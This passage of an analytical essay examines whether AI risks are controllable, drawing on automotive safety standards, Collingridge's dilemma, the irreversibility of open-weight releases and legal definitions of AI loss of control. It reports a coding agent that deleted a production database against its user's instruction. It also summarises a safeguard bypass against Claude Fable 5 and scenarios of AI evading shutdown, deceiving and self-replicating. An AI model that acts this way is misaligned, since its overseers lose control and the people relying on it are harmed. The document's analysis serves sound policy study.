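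Controllability only partly determines the result. The steering fault needs a fairly demanding level of safety work even when 99% of drivers can cope with it, but a deadly and uncontrollable fault that matters only in a situation drivers very rarely meet (E1) scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is ASIL A, the lowest level. A C3 rating obliges the maker to do more to prevent the fault, since few drivers could recover from it, but it does not keep the car off the road. When people call an AI risk uncontrollable, they often mean something much stronger, that nobody should take the risk at all.

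Engineers rate the system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, so a maker cannot get a low rating by pointing to protections that might fail. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it tested deliberately dangerous copies of gpt-oss-120b.

### Where the car standard stops short

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the definitions used in ISO 26262. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's moral standards. Engineers can estimate how many drivers would crash, but deciding how many crashes are too many requires a value judgement. The standard covers only physical injury to people caused by a malfunction.

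This last restriction leaves out much of what worries people about AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that every AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email on request has not malfunctioned. (Carmakers have a second standard, ISO 21448, for harm from functions that work as intended but are inadequate.)

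The percentages are also hard to apply to misuse. A driver whose steering pulls to the left wants to avoid a crash, so it makes sense to ask how many drivers would succeed. But someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital wants the harm to happen, so the people who might avoid it are the potential victims and those who protect them. Even if 99% of a model's users are harmless, one of the others could injure thousands of people, whereas a driver who fails to hold the wheel usually harms only those nearby.

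Even within the car industry, the definition fails when there is no driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that controllability will generally rise to C3 in highly automated cars, because the person inside may be blind or never have learned to drive. Taken literally, the definition would classify every dangerous fault in such a car as uncontrollable, however well the car could handle the fault itself.

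Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, propose to rate the vehicle's own fallback instead. They call this property transferability, the ability to switch from the main driving system to a backup that brings the vehicle to a safe condition before the fault can cause harm, without creating new dangers. Its classes run from T0, a seamless handover to a full backup, to T3, no workable backup. They add a second property, predictability, which is how well pedestrians and other drivers can tell what the vehicle is about to do. The backup could still qualify as an external controller in ISO/IEC's sense, because ISO/IEC treats the part that provides controllability as a separate system from the AI.

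The proposal also separates the fallback that the designers claim from the one that tests support in given conditions:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}$$

Suppose the designers of a truck claim class T1 because it can pull onto the shoulder when a sensor fails. Where parked cars block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, and the evidence supports only T2. The gap between the two classes is 2 − 1 = 1, so the maker has to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. If the gap were 2 or more, the claim would be invalid for those conditions. These classes are not part of ISO 26262, and Shinde and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for others to set. The gap is also worth measuring in AI systems. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, protected less in practice than its designers intended.

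### Control as setting and achieving goals

ISO 26262 works because engineers already know which harms they want to prevent. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell start by asking what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it will happen whatever anyone does, and a person who wins the lottery honestly was not in control of winning.

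The *entity* is whoever sets the goal, such as a person, a company, a government or a loose community like mathematicians. The *system* is whatever the entity uses to achieve the goal. The two can overlap. When the United States set out to put a man on the moon, the government chose the goal and was also part of the system, which involved up to 400,000 workers. Some AI agents may also count as entities if they pursue goals consistently enough.

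On this account, being in control has four requirements:

- **Goals that the entity can set and change.** A tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight. If he refuses to give up on the original flight, he may lose the whole trip.
- **A working control loop.** The system has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. A truck driver dazzled by the sun fails at sensing, a drunk one at deciding, and one whose brakes have failed at intervening.
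- **Requisite variety.** This term comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and means enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. A heater may lack the power for a blizzard, or a thermostat may take readings too rarely.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of the system must not work against the whole. The driver who stole the truck had a good control loop and enough capacity, but his goal was the wrong one for the company.

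Within the third requirement, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. If the owner of a powerful heater limits its output to save fuel, the room may freeze just as it would with a weak one. Similarly, if a provider could monitor a hosted model but never looks at the logs, the risk is not under control, even though the provider has the means to control it.

A little notation connects this to controllable risk. Let $f(g, s)$ be "yes" when goal $g$ is plausible and system $s$ would achieve it reliably. An entity is in control of $g$ if it has at least one system available for which

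$$f(g, s) = \text{yes}$$

Let $g$ be the goal of keeping some harm below a stated limit. The risk is controllable by that entity if the entity has such a system, whether or not the system gives it any power over the cause of the harm.

Control in this sense depends on the person and the goal, so it makes little sense to ask whether a situation is under control without naming both. The *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five, and the captain lost the ship and his life. Some surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but kept control of two goals that mattered more to them, staying alive and reaching America.

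### Keeping control without controlling the AI

Chin and colleagues conclude that people may be able to keep control of what they care about, such as food, shelter and friendship, without directly controlling AI systems. They think most writing on loss of control focuses too much on constraining the AI and too little on strengthening the human systems that supply those things.

The ozone layer is a good precedent, and the paper mentions it as a control loop that worked for humanity as a whole. Scientists detected that gases called CFCs were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually recovered, although nobody removed the CFCs already in the air. CFCs are an easier case than software because they eventually break down and don't copy themselves, but people did bring the risk within limits after the gases had escaped.

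People also sometimes control an AI perfectly well and still lose what they wanted from it. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. The company drastically slowed hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could have switched the assistant off at any time, but it had still lost part of its ability to meet its goal of serving customers well.

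Chin and colleagues grant that an AI might cause more disturbance than any human system could cope with, and that if an AI could completely undermine human oversight, strengthening human systems would not save people's ability to achieve their goals. Someone like Yampolskiy, who has a superintelligence in mind, can therefore accept their framework and still conclude that people must control the AI or lose everything. His disagreement with them would then be about how capable AI will become compared with the defences around it, which a definition of control can't settle. For the AI systems of 2026, defenders can reduce many of the relevant harms, such as fraud or attacks on poorly protected computers, from outside the model, though this doesn't mean that they are doing enough.

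A more serious complaint is that the definition makes loss of control an everyday event. Chin and colleagues accept this, writing in their conclusion that loss of control happens all the time, as when people miss trains, companies damage goods, governments lose elections and societies suffer epidemics. If a missed train is a loss of control, a law that required companies to report every loss of control involving AI would send the regulator more trivial reports than it could handle. The election example is also odd, because the governing party loses control of its goal of staying in power when voters exercise their own control by removing it.

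Chin and colleagues would answer that the useful distinction is whether a failure is recoverable. They compare systems whose failures die away with systems whose failures grow. A driver who skids might lose control for a moment and recover, or might hit a pedestrian and cause harm that nobody can reverse. This is a reasonable way to rank failures, but they concede the main point by using it, because we can then infer almost nothing about how bad an event was from the phrase "loss of control" alone. The phrase is more useful for AI if it keeps a narrower meaning.

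Barrett and colleagues define the term almost as broadly. They use a safety engineering method called STAMP, under which a system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, and any departure from them is a loss of control. Unlike Chin and colleagues, they begin by listing the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, so a missed train counts only if it is on the list. This makes the broad definition workable for a particular system, but it also makes the definition depend on the list's writers, who may not have thought of the harm that eventually occurs.

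Another weakness of treating control as the achievement of goals is that people can abandon goals they are failing to achieve. Chin and colleagues count the ability to do this as part of control, and mention a job applicant who decides to retire early after enough rejections. That may be sensible for him, but a developer or a government could keep every risk "under control" by accepting more harm each year. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as reliable. They do say that giving up at the first failure is itself a loss of control, but this helps only a little. ISO 26262 is stricter, since a carmaker can't turn C3 into C2 by announcing that 80% of drivers is now good enough. Someone who claims that a risk is controllable should likewise set a limit in advance.

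### Collingridge's dilemma

Carmakers can set limits in advance because they have a century of crashes to learn from. With a new technology, nobody knows which harms to list. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the economy and daily life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge illustrated this with the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Later generations knew about the deaths and the pollution, but by then they had built their towns around driving.

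Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He thought that decision-makers should assume they will make mistakes and choose options that they can correct later. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if it meets these criteria:

- People can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply.
- The mistake does little damage before they correct it.
- They can correct it quickly and at low cost.

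He also favoured choices that keep other options open, and choices that turn out tolerably even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Klarna's decision did fairly well by these standards. Customers soon noticed the bad service, the damage was modest, and the company could hire people again.

The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Governments banned CFCs after industry had come to rely on them, so late control is sometimes possible when the harm is clear and substitutes exist. People can also foresee some harms early, as OpenAI tried to do by testing gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses before publishing it. Correctability also has drawbacks, because a company that releases a new product slowly and keeps the old one running gives up some of the new product's benefits and may lose customers to a competitor that does neither. The criteria help little with a risk whose first occurrence would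 be a catastrophe, because such a risk fails the second criterion however quickly people could act afterwards.

For AI, the criteria can conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it closely and perhaps find its faults sooner, but the developer can no longer correct every copy. Hosting the model keeps it correctable but limits outside scrutiny, and it doesn't remove Collingridge's dilemma. Once hospitals and businesses have organised their work around a hosted model, its provider can still switch it off in seconds, but may hesitate because of the harm that would cause.

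## What cannot be undone once weights are released

After a company publishes a model's weights, it can close the download page, stop supporting the model or offer a safer version, but it can never again be the only one that has the weights.

As Tse and colleagues note, a developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but once the weights are published, hosting can no longer be the only means of access. The two choices are therefore unequal even before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

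### Why one surviving copy is enough

A downloaded model works without an internet connection. Anyone who has it can copy it to a memory stick for a friend or upload a duplicate, called a mirror, to another site. They can also fine-tune it, merge it with another model or compress it to fit a smaller machine. Each of these changes produces a derivative, a different file that keeps most of the original's abilities. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several countries with different laws.

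A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and making one takes only some storage and bandwidth. Even if a publisher somehow eliminated every copy but one, the person with that copy could put the model back on the internet the same afternoon. By contrast, a carmaker that gets back 95% of its faulty cars in a recall has removed most of the danger, because the remaining owners can't duplicate theirs.

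Some invented numbers show how unlikely full deletion is. Suppose only 1,000 people have a model, and each of them is 99% likely to delete it when asked, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Popular models have far more holders than that, and many of them would refuse. The publisher also couldn't tell whether it had succeeded, since a download counter doesn't record who kept the file or passed it on.

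Releasing weights is irreversible in practice, with some exceptions. A developer that notices a mistake before anyone has downloaded the file can take it down. It might recover weights that it gave to a dozen named laboratories under contract, although Meta's experience with LLaMA 1 suggests this would be difficult. The release becomes permanent once copies reach people whom the developer can't identify or compel to delete them, which probably takes minutes for a model that many people are waiting for.

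### What a publisher can still take back

Taking back a release can mean several things that differ greatly in difficulty: withdrawing the official download, deleting every copy, ending use of the model, or undoing the harm it has done.

| Aim | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the official download or service | Easy | Easy, though customers suffer |
| Delete every copy | Impossible to guarantee once strangers have it | Possible, unless someone has stolen the weights |
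| End all use | Possible to reduce, at some cost; impossible to enforce everywhere | Possible |
| Undo harm already done | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

The entries for harm are the same because switching off a model doesn't reverse what people have already done with it. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can make people forget a fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl, whichever kind of model produced it.

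A publisher has partial influence over the use of an open-weight model. It can ask hosting companies to remove the model, and it can offer users a better alternative. Casper and colleagues agree that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible. Many people who might casually misuse the model won't search for it on obscure sites, but reduced access also hinders researchers and businesses that depend on it.

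### Models that survived their withdrawal

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity (abusive or offensive output). By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had also put it into service just before Microsoft withdrew it. Few publishers could react much faster than Microsoft did. The untested model was not necessarily dangerous, but Microsoft had lost the chance to test it before deciding whether outsiders should have it.

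Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator created by the American company Runway in 2022, had been public for much longer. Its training data came from a collection in which Stanford researchers later found links to sexual images of children. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained work. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion piece by campaigners who had pressed for the removal, says the model was downloaded over 6 million times in the preceding month. It also says that the model was still available on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives.

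Within about ten days, volunteers had a copy back on Hugging Face. In November 2025, the site showed 2.36 million beside that copy, a figure that normally means downloads over the past month. These counts include automated and repeated downloads, and the later one covers a single copy, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. If they are even roughly accurate, people were still downloading the model on a large scale more than a year after its creator withdrew it.

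Obsolescence probably explains part of any decline. ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another archival upload, describes the 2022 model as several major generations behind. When better models appear, most people switch to them, and the old model adds less to what an attacker could do without it. But its abilities remain the same, and it becomes easier to run as hardware gets cheaper. Obsolescence protects most where defenders also improve, as when software companies fix the flaws an old model can exploit. It protects less where the danger stays constant, as with a recipe for a poison, which will work as well in ten years as it does today.

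The largest known withdrawal shows that removal has some effect. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models built to reproduce the likeness of real people, most of them female celebrities, and deleted at least 50,000. Users had some warning and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, organised an archive and wrote software to move models in batches. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate site for finding them.

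That site lets people search for a model by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, so a platform could use hashes to block them, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared where a reporter could find them, and others may survive on private disks. The deletions ended easy access for casual visitors to Civitai, but determined people could still get the models.

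A more recent case is Mage-Flow, a small image generator that Microsoft's researchers in Asia released on July 22, 2026. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), they used the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the files. A Hugging Face user, M-vdBerg, reports in *Mage-Flow* having downloaded the model around July 30, before Microsoft removed it, and offers an unmodified copy. The model runs in about 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive home graphics card can provide. This user is the only source here for the removal and gives no reason for it.

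M-vdBerg promises to take the mirror down if a rights holder asks, but that would remove only one copy, and the licence lets other people post theirs. He repeats Microsoft's condition that the model is for research only, but he has no way to check who follows it. He says the files are identical to the ones he downloaded, but he never filled in the code identifying Microsoft's original version. When a publisher removes the official copy, the remaining users have to trust strangers about what they are running, so a withdrawal can leave honest users somewhat less safe.

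### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, was withdrawn and then made available again in June 2026. Anthropic had released it on June 9 with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting it that bypassed some of these safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

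At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who still had access that evening, ran a script that sent the model a greeting once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

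Access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Every user got the change at once, whether they wanted it or not. The government could also restore access in stages. It let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, several days before Fable 5 returned for general use.

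Microsoft could do none of this with WizardLM-2, although it also acted within hours. But suspending Fable 5 did not retrieve the answers it had given in its three days of service. And if Anthropic is right that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, the suspension did not remove the ability that had alarmed the government. These models included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it was specific enough for others to check.

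The episode also showed a drawback of being able to withdraw a model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those people lost access on a Friday evening through no fault of their own, whereas a user with downloaded weights would have been unaffected.

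### What a legal order to recall a model can reach

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission can first open a dialogue with the provider and may accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. The power took effect on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*), and the Act allows fines for providers that don't comply.

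Against a hosted model, such a request could achieve nearly everything that the American order achieved. Against published weights, it could make the publisher close its download page, warn the businesses it knows about and ask sharing sites to remove mirrors. Its reach beyond that depends on definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces:

- *Withdrawal* is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and *recall* is any measure aiming to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions concern the aim, so a provider could presumably comply while copies survived. They also cover AI *systems*, whereas Article 93 concerns *models*, so lawyers have some room to argue about what recalling a model requires.
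- A *provider* develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. M-vdBerg, who offers Microsoft's model and says so, doesn't seem to be one. A company that modifies a model heavily can become the provider of the result, as Tse and colleagues note.
- A *deployer* is anyone using a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist with a copy at home is therefore outside the group from whom a recall is supposed to retrieve it.
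- *Making available on the market* refers to the Union market and to commercial activity, so the rule does not cover a copy that circulates only in Brazil.

Better drafting could close some of these gaps, but authorities still can't delete a file if they can't find its holder. The law has more power over how people use a model. A court can convict someone of producing sexual images of children regardless of which model they used or where they got it, and the threat of prosecution may discourage people from using a model they could still easily obtain.

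### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices long before anyone released a language model's weights. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its future value to people is uncertain. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Arrow and Fisher showed that simply comparing expected benefits makes development look better than it is, because the comparison ignores the chance to learn more and choose differently. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both results hold even if the person deciding isn't averse to risk. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions rests on much the same idea.

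An invented example applies this to weights. A developer has a new model that is either safe or harmful. There are two periods, and after the first, the developer learns whether the model is safe. The numbers measure the total benefit to society in each period.

| | Benefit per period if safe | Benefit per period if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | −60 |
| Hosted access | 4 | −20 |
| No access | 0 | 0 |

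Open release does more good if the model is safe, since more people can use and adapt it, and more damage if it is harmful. It also lasts for both periods whatever the developer learns. A developer that hosts the model first can publish it in the second period if it proves safe and switch it off if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of harm, the two plans are worth

$$\text{release now: } 0.9 \times (10 + 10) + 0.1 \times (-60 - 60) = 6$$

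$$\text{host first: } 0.9 \times (4 + 10) + 0.1 \times (-20 + 0) = 10.6$$

Hosting first is clearly better, even though releasing now also has a positive expected value. If the chance of harm is 1%, releasing now is better, with an expected value of 18.6 compared to 13.66 for hosting first, because by hosting first the developer would give up a large and nearly certain benefit to guard against something very unlikely. The two plans are equally good when the chance of harm is about 5.7%.

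Hosting first is better only because the developer can learn during the first period. If it learned nothing, it would still do best to publish in the second period, with an expected value of 3. At a 10% chance of harm, hosting first would be worth 1.6 + 3 = 4.6, less than the 6 from releasing now. The difference between 10.6 with learning and 4.6 without it is what Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

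Irreversibility matters as much as learning. If the developer could fully recall published weights after the first period, releasing now would be worth 3 + 9 = 12 at the same 10% risk, more than hosting first would be. The developer in the example should wait because the model might be harmful and the developer couldn't recall it after release.

Developers can't count on learning whether a model is dangerous before they release its weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Some dangers also stay hidden while a model is only hosted, because outsiders can't retrain it as freely as they could if its weights were published.

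The example can allow for this. Suppose that hosting reveals a harmful model only with probability $q$, and that otherwise the developer sees nothing wrong and publishes. At a 10% chance of harm, hosting first is then worth

$$4.6 + 6q$$

which exceeds 6 when $q$ is above about 23%. Fairly poor detection would therefore be enough to justify waiting under these assumptions, but a period of hosting in which nobody looks for problems would not.

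Developers can arrange the waiting period before releasing weights so that they learn more from it. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then other users got broader access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

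Waiting also achieves less if somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model, because the harm would then occur whatever the first developer did. This argument is easy to abuse, since every developer in a race can point to the others, but it is sometimes true.

### What withholding can cost permanently

Defenders of open release can reasonably dispute the example's assumption that hosting a model for a period does no lasting damage. If hospitals, schools and governments come to depend on a few companies that keep the best models to themselves, publishing those models later may not end that dependence. Tse and colleagues count wider distribution of power among the main benefits of open weights, alongside research that needs direct access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights very seriously, mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled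 independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Delaying release postpones such research, and its results may then come too late for the models it would have made safer.

The Fable 5 suspension gives some support to the worry about power. Users in every country lost access to the model because of one government's order, and Bove notes that Anthropic still faces the risk that the government could switch off its models whenever it sees fit. People who rely on a hosted model depend on the decisions of its provider and of anyone who can give the provider orders. Publishing the weights protects them from this permanently, because released copies cannot be recalled.

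Releasing weights and withholding them can both cause losses that may be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice preserves the more valuable options, which is not always secrecy. A developer that withholds weights has the advantage of being able to change its mind later, but it can't give back the time others spent without them. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, hosting first is ahead by 4.6, so it would be the wrong choice if the delay did lasting damage worth more than that. Nobody has measured such damage well enough to give a figure for an actual model, and estimates of the chance of harm are not much better.

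## What loss of control over an AI system means

Writers on AI safety usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can't make an AI system do what they want or stop it from doing something else. This differs from losing control over who has a model. When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, it could no longer decide who had the model, but anyone with a copy could still switch that copy off.

Beyond that, they differ, and the field has no generally accepted definition, as Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. This matters in practice because lawmakers have started to use the phrase. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that AI developers should report, as noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research.

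### Three definitions, clause by clause

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaces the last condition with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

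The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which concerns risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The third definition comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which makes a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system meets the definition if it

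- acts contrary to its instructions or programming,
- departs from rules that people have set,
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation,
- operates beyond its intended scope,
- pursues goals that people did not intend,
- subverts oversight or shutdown, or
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

| Definition | Whose control | Control over what | Must control be hard to regain? |
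|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's | The operation of one or more AI systems | Yes, with no clear path |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | The same | Yes, extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | That of "humans", unspecified | Directing, modifying or shutting down a model | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | That of designers or operators | The system's obedience to instructions, rules, limits and goals | No |

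The report's definition is narrow because it requires a system to be outside "anyone's" control. If a thief steals a model and it obeys him, this is not a loss of control under either edition, however much damage he does. The bill's definition is too broad, because designers and operators can want different things. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to give medical advice, and a clinic that uses it tells it to give some. The chatbot acts contrary to its operator's instruction if it refuses and breaks its designer's rule if it complies. Under a literal reading of the bill, both are losses of control.

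The two editions of the report also classify some cases differently. Suppose an AI system has spread through a country's power stations, and engineers know they could stop it by shutting down the grid for a month. The 2025 wording arguably doesn't apply, because the path to regaining control is clear, but the 2026 wording does, because the shutdown would be extremely costly. Now suppose a system evades every attempt to stop it for a weekend, until a technician finds a forgotten switch. Only the 2025 wording applies, because nobody had a clear path that weekend, but regaining control took little effort in the end. The newer wording is probably better, since it depends less on what people happened to know at the time, but it may not be possible to apply it until the event is over. It also doesn't specify what counts as "extremely costly", or for whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global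 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out six months later, still uses the 2025 wording.

Whether recovery is possible also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that better engineering could turn some "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. For instance, if people can shut down power plants by hand, an AI system that has taken over the plants' computers can't stop them. The same AI system could therefore cause a permanent loss of control in one country and a temporary loss in a better-prepared one.

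Neither edition makes harm part of the definition. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording because he thinks it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording itself does not set that limit. An earlier version of the report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that an irreversible loss of control is "not necessarily catastrophic". A program that copied itself around the internet forever and did nothing else would be an example. Barrett and colleagues report one view that losing control is a harm in itself, and writers who hold it would still object to such a program.

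The word "or" makes the EU definition ambiguous. A patient who has lost the ability to walk or talk can do neither, so the Code could be read as requiring that people lose all three abilities. It could also be read as covering the loss of any one of them, which is how Stix and colleagues read it when they test cases against it. The two readings differ greatly, because people often fail to direct AI systems reliably but can nearly always shut them down. The Code's next sentence doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it only gives examples of how the risks may arise, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

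The definitions also differ on whether loss of control requires an AI system to act against oversight. Loss of control is called *active* when an AI system undermines oversight and *passive* when people stop supervising systems they have come to depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both. Nearly all the bill's clauses describe misbehaviour, so the bill would mostly not cover a society that handed its decisions to AI systems that follow instructions.

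### An agent that deletes a database

Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped an entire production database, the live one a business runs on, even though its user had told it not to change anything. Suppose the user notices and switches the agent off at once.

If an AI agent deletes a database and its user regains control within a minute, neither edition of the international report counts this as loss of control, because the user had a clear path to regaining control at no cost. Rebuilding the database might be expensive, but that money goes to repairing the harm rather than regaining control. If there was no backup, the data are gone forever, even though the agent is back under control.

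The bill counts this incident as loss of control because the agent acted contrary to an instruction. The agent also departed from a rule and probably went beyond its intended scope. The incident counts even though the user could switch the agent off, and whether or not the database was important.

Under the EU Code, the case counts as loss of control if losing one of the three abilities is enough, because the user could shut the agent down but couldn't reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues accept that the wording allows this reading but doubt that the drafters meant it. The Code treats loss of control as a *systemic* risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the companies that build on a model, and one deleted database meets neither condition. That argument seems right about the single event, but the Code asks developers to assess risks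 in advance, and an agent that ignores a plain instruction is relevant evidence even if the deletion itself doesn't count as loss of control.

A fourth definition, from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), describes a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. By this definition, a user with a backup has kept control because he can reverse the outcome, while a user without one arguably has not, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases.

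The bill's broad definition of loss of control matters less than it would in a law that required companies to report every incident. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the most advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely such incidents are. Testers have good reason to record small failures, which may be early signs of large ones. But if another law borrowed the definition for a different purpose, such as deciding when to shut down a company's systems, its breadth would do harm.

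### Lost sources and straying aircraft

Other industries used the phrase "loss of control" long before AI developers did, and Stix and colleagues looked to them for a definition to borrow. They found that in the nuclear industry, it can mean that a licence holder has lost a radioactive source or that a chain reaction has run away, as at Chernobyl. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. Military documents use it both for an adversary gaining control of a weapon and for lost or stolen information.

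Loss of control can concern custody, meaning who has something, or behaviour, meaning what it does. A radioactive source that has ended up in a scrapyard gives off the same radiation as before, but its owner doesn't know where it is and the people nearby don't know what it is. Someone has to find it and lock it up again. An aircraft that has left its flight path still belongs to the airline and still has its pilots on board, but they have to get it to respond.

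The AI definitions mainly concern behaviour. A thief who can direct a stolen model has taken custody of it, but humans can still direct it, modify it or shut it down. Only the bill might cover the theft, if the thief's use counts as operation beyond the scope the model's designers intended.

Stix and colleagues conclude that other industries offer little help, because the meanings vary even within one industry and none covers a system that itself causes the loss of control. They are right that nobody can adopt a definition from another industry unchanged, but the survey helps explain why people misunderstand each other. An official who has worked on nuclear materials or data breaches may take "loss of control" to mean that something has gone missing, while an aviation engineer will think of something that has stopped responding.

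### Apollo Research's three degrees

Since they couldn't find a settled definition, Stix and colleagues examined what AI researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and filtered them in three steps:

1. The text had to contain a scenario, with either a detailed story or a detailed argument about how an AI system could bring about some outcome.
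2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions, namely those in the EU Code, the bill, the 2025 international report and the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios.
3. The outcome had to be concrete enough for someone to estimate its economic cost. This left 12.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

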